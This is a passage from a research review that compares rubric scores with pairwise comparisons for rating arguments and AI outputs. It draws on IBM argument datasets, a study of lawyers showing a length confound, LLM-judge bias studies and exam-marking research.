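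Scoring also produces a ranking from relatively few judgments. Leaving ties aside, scoring *n* arguments orders n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so scoring 30 critiques orders 435 pairs. These orderings are not independent evidence, however, because one badly mistaken score can misorder all 29 pairs that include its critique. Pairwise comparison also doesn't require raters to judge all 435 pairs, since a Bradley–Terry model can estimate the order of pairs that nobody compared.

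### IBM's test of scores against comparisons

*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), from IBM, was the largest early test of whether separate judgements of arguments agree with comparisons between them. It collected 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words from debate-club members and the public. For each argument, 15 to 17 crowd workers answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. The argument's score was the share who said yes. Workers also compared about 14,000 pairs of arguments on the same side of an issue.

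Individual workers barely agreed on the yes/no question. Their average kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.10, against 0.42 for the comparisons. Their averaged answers were still informative. The argument with the higher average score won 75 per cent of the comparisons, and 84.3 per cent of those in which the scores differed by more than 0.5.

These match rates are probably too high for arguments in general. Toledo and colleagues compared only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, which left out the hardest cases. In the early rounds they also gave workers test comparisons marked against the individual scores and dropped anyone who got 30 per cent or more wrong, so they partly selected workers whose comparisons agreed with the scores.

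The comparisons looked more repeatable. When new workers judged 500 of the pairs a few months later, the share preferring each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. Splitting the yes/no answers for each argument in half gave a correlation of only 0.53 between the halves. But this test favoured the comparisons, because the 500 pairs came from a set that already excluded close votes and each half of the yes/no data had as few as seven answers per argument. The comparisons also formed few cycles, with 96.2 per cent of 892 triples consistent, although the minimum score gap made cycles less likely.

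Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, extended the approach to 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, with ten workers rating each argument. They kept the yes/no question because they expected workers to use a finer scale differently from one another. Their main score was an average that gave more weight to workers who usually agreed with others.

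To check the scores, they sampled 150 pairs from each of four bands of score gap and had seven workers compare each pair. They required 70 per cent agreement, so they discarded pairs on which the workers split 4–3. The last column below adds those pairs back, on the assumption that the scores would have matched the majority for half of them.

| Gap between the two scores | Pairs discarded | Match on the remaining pairs | Match with discarded pairs added back |
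|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 15% | 66% | 64% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6% | 90% | 88% |
| Over 0.75 | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Filtering therefore raises the match rate by only one to three points. The equal-sized samples are more misleading, because fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs have a gap above 0.75. The perfect match in that band is almost no evidence of how a typical pair would match.

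The same gap in scores also means different things under different scoring formulas. Gretz and colleagues tried a second formula, which estimates the probability that an argument's true label is "yes" and pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. It put 19.5 per cent of pairs in the top band, but the scores in that band matched only 88 per cent of the comparisons, even after the researchers had discarded 13 per cent of the pairs.

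Both studies asked raters a yes/no question rather than giving them a rubric, so neither tests written criteria directly. But Gretz and colleagues also had three experts rate 100 of the arguments on ten dimensions from Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy. On every dimension, the fifth of arguments with the highest crowd scores did better than those in the middle, which did better than the lowest fifth. So the crowd's yes/no scores track recognised kinds of quality, at least for arguments of a sentence or two.

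### Criteria can miss what matters

Sadler's main objection is that any list of criteria is a sample from a much longer one. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have gone on. Some essays will be good in ways the chosen criteria don't cover. Experienced markers know of essays that are brilliant overall without being outstanding on every criterion, and others that do well on every criterion but are mediocre overall.

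Sadler reports that many markers deal with this by forming an overall impression, then adjusting the scores on the criteria until the total agrees with it. If this is common, it undermines the claim that a rubric shows why an argument scored as it did, because markers are choosing scores to fit a verdict they reached in some other way. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

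Part of the problem is specific to teaching. A teacher who has published the criteria can't fairly add another after reading the essays. Researchers who rate arguments have made no such promise, so they can read a sample, add what the rubric missed and score everything again. They can also write a new rubric for each question, as Akyürek and colleagues did, or leave the overall score to the rater's judgement, as Cooper and colleagues do in their seven-part rubric for philosophical critiques.

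Sadler's objection still partly holds when the best argument is one that nobody expected. But he also suggests a stringent test of a rubric, which is to look for excellent work that scores badly on some criterion and mediocre work that scores well on all of them. Researchers can run this test on a few dozen arguments before rating begins. A holistic comparison can reward a quality the rubric doesn't list, but only if the rater notices it, and researchers can't tell from the verdict whether the rater did.

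### The halo effect

A rater who is impressed by an argument's prose may also give it high marks for evidence and logic. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*. When it occurs, scores on six criteria may amount to little more than one measurement. The total may still be sound if the overall impression was sound, but the separate scores no longer show what is wrong with the argument.

Scores on different criteria can correlate highly because raters let one judgment influence another, or because the qualities really do go together. Eckes and Jin (2022) call the first an illusory halo and the second a true halo. An economist who reasons carefully, for example, probably also chooses evidence carefully. The 0.81 correlation between cogency and effectiveness in Wachsmuth and colleagues' data could therefore reflect the arguments, the raters or both.

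In a study of narrative writing in a large testing programme, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found that the usual grid layout of a rubric led raters to score in a way that looked like a halo effect. A different layout might partly remove this pattern.

Researchers who need trustworthy scores on each criterion can assign each criterion to a different rater, but each rater then has to read the whole argument to produce one score.

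### The weighting problem

A total score also depends on how much each criterion counts. Suppose two economists argue for a higher minimum wage. Argument A compares employment on either side of a state border after one state raised its minimum, but barely considers whether employers cut hours instead of jobs. Argument B has thinner data but deals carefully with hours, prices and automation. A rater scores both out of 10:

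| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 9 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 6 | 6 |
| Reply to objections | 3 | 8 |
| **Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%** | **6.9** | **5.9** |
| **Total with weights of 20%, 30% and 50%** | **5.1** | **6.8** |

The order reverses even though the rater's opinion of the arguments is the same in both totals. A much smaller change in the weights would also reverse it. With weights of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, A leads by 6.3 to 6.2, but with weights of 35, 30 and 35 per cent, B leads by 6.35 to 6.0.

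Sadler points out that markers have no accepted principle for choosing weights. He also objects to adding the scores at all, because strength on one criterion can then make up for weakness on another. If a good argument had to score at least 4 on every criterion, A would fail whatever the weights. Researchers could instead choose the weights that best reproduce experts' overall verdicts, but the standard would then be the holistic judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

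The best reply is that a rater who has to choose between A and B makes the same trade-off, but no one else can see how. With rubric scores, anyone who dislikes the weights can apply their own.

For many pairs of arguments, the ranking doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted. If one argument scores at least as well as another on every criterion, it can't rank lower under any set of positive weights. Researchers can report how many of their rankings hold under any reasonable choice of weights and treat the rest as unsettled.

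### Which benchmarks use which format

Several prominent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that draw on professional judgement use rubrics, though GDPval is the main exception. One that does is HealthBench, which covers medical conversations. Its developers worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

| Benchmark | Material | Tasks | How graders judge the answers |
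|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 5,000 | 48,562 rubric criteria |
| PRBench | Legal and financial questions | 1,100 | 19,356 rubric criteria |
| ResearchRubrics | Research reports on varied topics | 101 | 2,593 rubric criteria |
| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations | 220 in the public set | Comparison with an expert's work |

Rubrics appeal to benchmark designers partly because they save expert time. Experts write the criteria once, and an LLM judge can then apply them to any number of answers. PRBench's criteria are meant to be objective enough for this, since each describes one thing that an answer either does or doesn't do. Even so, two experts who checked the same answers reached a kappa of only 0.59. The LLM judge that Akyürek and colleagues chose agreed with the experts about as well, with a kappa of 0.60.

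Sharma and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with people much better when the "partly satisfied" option was removed, though having fewer options makes agreement easier anyway. Agreement was much worse when a language model expanded the criteria. Short, human-written criteria with a few concrete examples worked best.

Patwardhan and colleagues had reasons to prefer comparison. GDPval's tasks call for slides, spreadsheets and videos as well as text, and experts judge the results partly on style and layout, which are hard to break down into criteria. Comparison also has no maximum score, because researchers can replace the human expert's work with stronger work once AI systems regularly beat it.

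Each pairwise comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average, and experts agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks also wrote detailed scoring rubrics to make the grading more consistent and transparent.

Other benchmarks combine rubric scoring with comparison. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench, which scores a report on criteria such as insight and readability by comparing it with a reference report.

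LLM judges can both apply rubrics and make pairwise comparisons. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, keeps GDPval's comparisons but has a small Google model judge them. That model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72 per cent). The sample is tiny, but if the result holds up, saving expert time is no longer much of a reason to prefer rubrics.

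## A direct test with lawyers, and the effect of length

IBM's crowd workers judged arguments of a sentence or two and had no written criteria. *JudgmentBench* comes closer to what an expert panel would do with a serious argument. Practising lawyers either compared full-length pieces of legal work side by side or scored them against a detailed rubric. The comparisons did much better, but a large part of their advantage seems to depend on the length of the texts.

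### Three versions of the same work

The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and Harvey's experts had written a rubric for each. Fourteen tasks concerned litigation and sixteen business transactions. One was to write counterarguments to a brief, and another was to write an email telling a client what it may not do between signing a deal and closing it.

Yang and colleagues had no independent measure of the quality of legal work, so they tried to create texts that differed in quality. They told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance, and generated 50 texts at each level for each task. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in the work of junior lawyers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose excellent texts over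 good ones in 69 per cent of comparisons, and good texts over intermediate ones in 67 per cent. With some other ways of varying quality, it chose the intended better text up to 90 per cent of the time, but Yang and colleagues wanted pairs that were hard enough to be a real test.

Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years in practice. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one text from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The format alternated from task to task, so no lawyer judged the same task both ways. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

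### Two measures of the same lead

In what follows, the "better" text is the one from the higher level, as Yang and colleagues intended. They measured how well each format recovered that order in two ways:

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate: share of individual judgments that favour the better text | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.127 (0.067 to 0.186) |
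| Rank correlation between the pooled order and the intended one | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |

Guessing gives a win rate of 0.5 and a rank correlation of 0. The comparisons have a useful lead over the rubrics in win rate, but rank correlation makes the comparisons look almost perfect and the rubrics almost worthless.

The measures differ so much because pooling cancels individual mistakes. Each task has three pairs of levels, so with 1,530 comparisons over 30 tasks, there were 17 comparisons per pair. If each judgment has an independent 67 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 17 is right about 93 per cent of the time. The actual results were close to that, with the pooled comparisons ranking good above intermediate on 28 of the 30 tasks, excellent above good on 25, and excellent above intermediate on 29.

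By the same arithmetic, if each judgment is right 54 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 64 per cent of the time. The averaged rubric scores got the same three pairs right on 18, 16 and 17 tasks respectively.

A rank correlation therefore depends on the size of the panel as well as the skill of its members. Russell Yang, the study's first author, said in a talk that enough judges would produce a perfect ranking even if each were right only 51 per cent of the time. It would take about 6,800 judgments per pair to get the order right 95 per cent of the time. Rank correlation is fine for ranking AI systems with a large pool of judgments. For a researcher who has one lawyer and two drafts, the win rate is more useful, and it means a mistake in one comparison out of three.

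Extra judgments help only if the errors are random. If a rubric gives points for the wrong things on some task, more scores make the wrong ranking look more certain. The same is true of pairwise comparisons if the lawyers share a bias.

Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3 per cent of the time, about what we would expect if each was right 67 per cent of the time. Two independent judges agree when both are right (0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45) or both are wrong (0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11), for a total of 56 per cent. If some pairs had been easy and others very hard, agreement would have been higher for the same average accuracy, so the pairs were probably about equally difficult.

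A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2 per cent of the time. This is close to the win rate, as expected when the majority is nearly always right. These figures don't measure how well lawyers agree about identical texts, because with 50 versions per level, different lawyers almost never compared the same pair. Rubric scores overlapped more often, 206 times, and had a reliability of 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate.

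### What the rubrics missed

Total scores varied widely, but scores on individual criteria rarely distinguished the quality levels. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent texts with intermediate ones on each criterion, the two got the same points 75.4 per cent of the time. The excellent text got more points in 14.1 per cent of cases and fewer in 10.5 per cent.

Harvey's criteria are often very specific. According to Yang, one task asks for the key facts in a witness's testimony, and its rubric awards points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. A capable model given the transcript will probably mention most of them, whether the prompt asks for excellent or intermediate work.

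Two other explanations did not fit the data. The scores were not bunched at the top of the scale, where good and excellent work would look alike. Removing penalties also made little difference, at least in the human scores, where the number of tasks with excellent work scored above intermediate work rose only from 17 to 19.

In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. A lawyer who noticed that one memo took a clear position and another hedged would often have had no item for recording it. This fits Sadler's complaint that any list of criteria leaves out qualities that matter.

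The rubrics may also have been partly right. Yang and colleagues labelled each text by the quality they asked Claude for, which Claude may not have produced. If two memos cover the same legal points, equal scores may be fair, even if one reads better. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate texts to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones. But its deductions for faults also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. A client might well care more about those faults than about depth.

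Yang accepted in his talk that a full answer would need a comparison with the best possible rubrics. The experiment also varied all six qualities together, whereas real work is usually strong in some respects and weak in others. When Yang and colleagues mixed the levels within a text, GPT-5.4 still did better by comparing (58 per cent) than by scoring (45 per cent), but they did not repeat this test with lawyers. All the tasks came from American commercial practice, so arguments in constitutional or criminal law might give different results.

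### The most experienced lawyers did worst

Comparisons had the higher win rate at every level of experience:

| Years in practice | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience did only slightly better than chance in either format. In his June 2026 talk, Yang suggested that the smaller advantage among senior lawyers came from the way rank correlation depends on the number of judgments, and he said the win rates were much more uniform. But the win rates above, from the November version of the study, fall with experience. The most senior group has only seven lawyers and the most junior only three, so a few individuals could be responsible for this decline.

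If the pattern is real, senior lawyers may read less carefully, or they may be better judges. If they are better judges, the "excellent" texts were not much better than the others, or were too long for a reader who values brevity.

The pattern also counts against the popular explanation that comparison works by letting experts use knowledge they can't put into words. If that were the reason, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from it. Yang and colleagues think the results fit better with a simpler explanation, that comparing two texts is easier than scoring one.

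### Two minutes per comparison

The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, about 60 per cent less than the median rubric score, which took 4.73. However, the three comparisons in each task reused the same three texts, so a lawyer had to read two new texts for the first pair, one for the second and none for the third, whereas every rubric score required a new text.

An isolated pair would probably take longer. If the lawyers spent all their time reading new texts, each text took about 1.9 minutes, so an isolated pair would take about 3.8 minutes. That is still less than one rubric score took, and much less than the 9.5 minutes needed to score both texts. This saving may not apply to other material. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated image captions both ways. Comparisons involved about twice as much reading and saved no significant time.

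The lawyers were probably skimming. In a typical pair, one text was about 600 words longer than the other, and those extra words alone would take more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Comparisons that took at least the median time were right 70.8 per cent of the time, against 64.9 per cent for quicker ones. Extra time made almost no difference to the accuracy of the rubric scores (54.4 against 53.7 per cent).

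Even a lawyer who is skimming can see which text is longer, and Yang and colleagues suggest that relying on such cues may partly explain why the comparisons were so quick.

### Reversing the lengths

Among the original texts, the one intended to be better was also longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, and excellent texts were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Always picking the longer text would have given far better results than the lawyers achieved, so they were clearly not following that rule. A bigger difference in length also had no clear effect on their choices, but they could still have had a general preference for the longer text.

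To test this, Yang and colleagues asked some of the lawyers to judge their old pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent text and had Claude write a new version of the intermediate one, longer than the excellent text by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent text had 1,500 words and the old intermediate text had 900, the new one would have about 2,100. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these comparisons.

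| Pair | Comparisons | Chose excellent, original lengths | Chose excellent, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

With the lengths reversed, the lawyers chose the supposedly worse text more than half the time. The overall drop was 26.7 points (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 41.1).

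Yang and colleagues then split the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a remainder (Q). They assumed that being longer helps the excellent text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was therefore associated with length. The model implies that the lawyers would have chosen the excellent text 57 per cent of the time if the two texts had been equally long. The estimate is imprecise, since the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6 to 57 per cent.

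The assumption that nothing else changes is doubtful. A longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, so the new intermediate text may have been better than the old one. In that case, part of L is a reasonable response to better work. But if Claude padded the text to reach the target, the new version may have been worse, in which case L underestimates the lawyers' preference for length. Yang and colleagues say that their method can't separate bias from substance. The lawyers had also seen the excellent text before, which could have affected their second verdict.

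Even so, the result makes the rank correlation of 0.908 much less impressive. If individual judgments are right 57 per cent of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 72 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent. Pooling makes a ranking look reliable whether the lawyers are responding to quality or to length.

This 57 per cent isn't directly comparable with the rubrics' 54 per cent, because nobody tested the rubrics with the lengths reversed. Their 54 per cent comes from the original texts, in which the better text was nearly always longer. Reversing the lengths might have pushed the rubrics' figure below 50 per cent, since a longer text has more chances to mention what a criterion asks for. Or the figure might hardly have changed, since both texts got the same points on most criteria. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the comparisons' lead would remain with the lengths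 reversed.

### When a language model is the judge

Yang and colleagues repeated the original task with eight LLM judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing than by scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the better text in 89 per cent of comparisons but gave it the higher rubric score only 46.5 per cent of the time. A program that only counted words would have been right in 99 per cent of comparisons, so the 89 per cent doesn't show that Claude judges legal work better than lawyers do.

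Yang and colleagues also tried to predict each judge's choices from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

It's easier to tell bias from good judgment when the right answer is known. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used 400 prompts with formatting rules that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They rewrote answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any rules. Then they told LLM judges to assess only the formatting, either by comparing two answers or by scoring each from 1 to 7.

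The original and the rewritten answer followed the rules equally well, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges gave the two answers identical scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time, although the instructions allowed ties.

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would also pass this test, so Tripathi and colleagues added answers that broke one, two or all three of the rules. With both formats, judges usually identified the answer that followed the rules. When the faulty answer sounded more assertive, the accuracy of the scores hardly changed, but the comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the faulty answer broke only one or two rules.

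Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test with everyday questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. They took the answer a judge had rejected, changed its style but not its content, and asked the judge again. The judge now preferred the restyled answer in about 35 per cent of comparisons, but its score overtook its rival's in only about 9 per cent of cases. The rates were similar for all three styles, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Making the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive also moved those chatbots well up a ranking based on comparisons, but had less effect on one based on scores.

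A difference in design could explain why these results seem to contradict the lawyers' experiment, where comparing worked better. In that experiment the longer text was nearly always the better one, whereas Tripathi and colleagues attached the attractive style to the worse answer. A format that makes judges more responsive to surface features will help in the first case and hurt in the second. Real arguments fall between these cases, because a longer critique may be more thorough or merely wordier.

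The result is limited evidence about argument quality. The judges were four open-weight models from 2024, much weaker than current ones. Whether an answer has three paragraphs is also unusually easy to score without a comparison, unlike the strength of a philosophical objection.

Later studies disagree about how much LLM judges still favour length:

- Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of MT-Bench answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They used a single prompt for the comparisons and limit their claim to it.
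- *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25. The longer of two summaries won about 74 per cent of the time, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words.
- In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers that had been expanded with filler, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off.

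The last result suggests that only some models have the bias, so researchers need to test the judge they plan to use. They can do this with little effort by padding a few dozen arguments with filler and checking whether the verdicts change. Another option is to change how the judge is trained. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge to give consistent verdicts whether it scores answers or compares them, although a consistent judge could still be biased in both formats.

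### Doctors who used both formats on the same answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of medical answers, had clinicians judge the same texts in both formats, which no lawyer in Yang and colleagues' study did. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of answers by 13 language models. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness.

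The answers they preferred tended to be longer, as in the lawyers' experiment. The preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one in 46 per cent of the 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness scores for both answers. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety.

Their own figures support a milder conclusion. Most of that 46 per cent were ties, which are common on a five-point scale when both answers are safe. The preferred answer was safer in 54 per cent of comparisons and less safe in only 4 per cent. So when clinicians rated the two answers differently for harmlessness, they preferred the safer one about 93 per cent of the time. When they rated them differently for accuracy, they preferred the more accurate one about 97 per cent of the time. Some of this match may be a halo effect, since the same person gave both the ratings and the preference.

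Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features best predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness together did slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness, with a fit of 0.588 against 0.551, where higher is better. Completeness is a matter of substance in a medical answer or a legal memo, though they group it with length and clarity as "surface" features. Length is the only one of the three that a reader can judge without understanding the text, and the study doesn't report how much length contributes alone.

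## Is comparing more accurate, or does it only add more judgements?

Trials of pairwise comparison usually collect ten or more judgements of each text, while an exam marker typically scores it once. If the comparisons give better results, the reason may be that people judge better with two texts in front of them, or only that each text was judged more times. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher argue for the second explanation. They describe comparison as ordinary multiple marking with a very simple mark scheme and "fancy statistics". If they are right, researchers could get the same benefit by collecting more scores for each text and analysing them better.

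### Comparisons rebuilt from marks

Benton and Gallacher used 150 essays of about 500 words from an English language exam for 16-year-olds. Sixteen experienced markers of that exam had compared random pairs of the essays, with each essay appearing in 13.4 comparisons on average. Another 17 markers, all new to that exam, had each scored all 150 essays.

Benton and Gallacher then replaced every real comparison with an artificial one. For example, if judge 1 had compared essays 131 and 20, they looked up the marks that marker 1 gave those essays and declared the one with the higher mark the winner, breaking ties at random. They kept the same pairs, number of judgements per essay and statistical model, but in the artificial comparisons nobody had chosen between two essays side by side.

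The *predictive value* of each set of scores was how well it correlated with the same students' results in English coursework and English literature. The artificial comparisons predicted those results about as well as the real ones. If anything, the real comparisons had an advantage, because experienced markers made them, while the marks behind the artificial ones came from people new to the exam paper.

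Comparison also took more time than marking to reach similar predictive accuracy. Each comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, so 13.4 comparisons per essay came to about 23 minutes of examiner time per essay. Marking an essay once took roughly 7 minutes, estimated from the markers' questionnaire answers. The comparisons therefore took about as long as triple marking but predicted the other results only about as well as double marking. The average of all 17 marks predicted those results better than either.

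The two formats seem to have measured nearly the same quality. Scores from the comparisons correlated at 0.80 with the average marks, and noise in the comparisons would have limited the correlation to about 0.85 even if both formats had measured exactly the same quality. The comparisons also didn't favour long essays more than the principal examiner did, unlike the lawyers' comparisons of legal work.

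Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, tested individual decisions rather than pooled ones. For each pair of exam scripts, Gill recorded which one an examiner had preferred and which had the higher original mark. In 16 of 20 data sets, the marks agreed better than the examiners' preferences with the students' results on other papers. Several data sets came from the same exercise, and marks did better in eight of the ten exercises. However, a script's mark is often the total of several smaller marks, and Gill did not compare how long the two methods took. The result therefore counts against the idea that comparing is more accurate, but it doesn't show that marking is more accurate for the same amount of time.

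One reason for these results may be that some examiners compare scripts by marking them. According to Research Matters (2022), a Cambridge journal on assessment, some judges found they could choose only by marking both scripts, even after being told not to.

Practice at comparing doesn't seem to improve marking either. In *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019) trained ten examiners both in the usual way and by having them rank essays before marking. The examiners' marks for history essays were more reliable after the usual training, although ranking helped slightly with the best and worst essays.

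### Correcting scores for severity

In Benton and Gallacher's data, single marks predicted less well than comparisons did. Correcting the marks for differences between markers removed almost half of that gap.

The simplest correction subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Suppose a strict rater's scores average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a lenient rater's average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The strict rater gives critique A 0.60, and the lenient rater gives critique B 0.75. The corrected scores are

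A: (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.10 = 1.5

B: (0.75 − 0.65) / 0.20 = 0.5

B had the higher raw score, but A stands out more from the other critiques its rater scored. Benton and Gallacher also tried a Rasch model, which treats each marker as a test question with its own difficulty, and it worked about as well.

The correction assumes that every rater received an equally good batch. That is roughly true of large random batches, but not of small ones. If a rater scores ten critiques and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, chance alone typically moves that rater's average by about 0.08 (0.25/√10). The correction still helps if raters' severities typically differ from the average by 0.15, but it adds more error than it removes if they differ by only 0.05. Researchers who want only a ranking can skip the correction if every rater scores every critique.

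In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones (2025) reanalysed published comparison studies using raw scores instead of modelled ones. The raw scores were less reliable and valid in only about a fifth of cases. This makes sense because a judge's severity cancels out in a comparison.

### Quick scores against pairs and rankings

If the number of judgements is what matters, the best format is the one that produces useful judgements fastest. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tried to speed up scoring by simplifying the mark scheme. Under the full scheme, an examiner places an essay in a level and then chooses an exact mark within that level. Their "levels-only" version drops the exact mark. Examiners give 0 to 6 for content and organisation and 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, for a total out of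 10.

Walland and Benton divided 450 English language essays into three sets of 150 with matching marks, and used a different set for each method so that examiners couldn't save time by remembering essays. Fifteen examiners compared random pairs, with 20 comparisons per essay. They also ranked packs of ten, with each essay in eight packs. Ten of them also gave levels-only scores, five per essay. Walland and Benton later dropped one examiner's comparisons and rankings because they fitted poorly with the other examiners'.

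Comparing a pair took 3.65 minutes on average, and ranking a pack of ten took about 31 minutes. A levels-only score took 3.13 minutes, and a mark under the full scheme took 8.92. Walland and Benton estimated the effect of using fewer judgements by repeatedly removing some at random and recalculating the results. Predictive value is the correlation with each student's mark for a similar essay in another exam.

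| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 8.9 | 0.50–0.73 (from earlier studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 6.3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 15.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pairs | 4 | 7.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 8 | 14.6 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
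| Pairs | 10 | 18.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 34.1 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Rankings | 2 packs | 6.1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Rankings | 3 packs | 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Rankings | 7.5 packs | 22.9 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Three levels-only scores took about as long as one full mark and predicted significantly better. Ten comparisons per essay predicted as well as the three scores but took nearly twice as long.

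The rankings had high reliability but low predictive value. The ranked essays may have been harder to predict, since the original marks also did slightly worse on them. The reliability figures for the levels-only scores were calculated differently, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. None of the differences in predictive value between pairs, rankings and levels-only scores was statistically significant. The case for quick scores therefore depends mainly on the difference in time, which Walland and Benton measured much more precisely.

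The predictive value of pairwise comparison didn't change when a follow-up study scored the other essay by comparison instead of marking. The original test used a mark for that score, which might seem to bias it towards marking.

### A better result for comparison

The exam study most favourable to comparison is *Rank ordering versus marking*, by Holmes, Black and Morin for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. It was part of a 2017 series on marking reliability and used 60 answers to each of three history questions. The questions asked students to evaluate sources or rival interpretations, so the answers are closer to argument than the English essays are.

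For each question, 12 to 15 examiners compared pairs and ranked all 60 answers. To keep the ranking manageable, the principal examiner first chose six or seven answers of different quality as anchors. Examiners placed each remaining answer between two anchors and then compared it with its neighbours. For both tasks, they used a diagram of what makes a good answer instead of the mark scheme. In a separate exercise, six to eight examiners marked the answers.

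Averaged over the three questions, marks, rankings and comparisons had correlations of 0.56 to 0.58 with the students' results on another history paper. Using one question, Holmes and colleagues found that about 4.2 comparisons per answer matched single marking and 5.0 matched double marking. Each comparison took five minutes and covered two answers, so five comparisons per answer took 12.5 minutes of examiner time per answer, compared with up to 30 minutes for double marking.

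This advantage is doubtful. Holmes and colleagues didn't time the marking, but assumed it took about as long as ranking, or 15 minutes per answer. The statistical model also starts to break down at about four comparisons per answer, so a few extra comparisons at that point make an unusually large difference. They say an exam board would need more than the minimum to be safe. Each examiner also saw most answers more than once, which probably made the comparisons faster.

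### The break-even point

A comparison records only which argument the rater judged better, so it has to be more accurate than separate scores to be equally useful.

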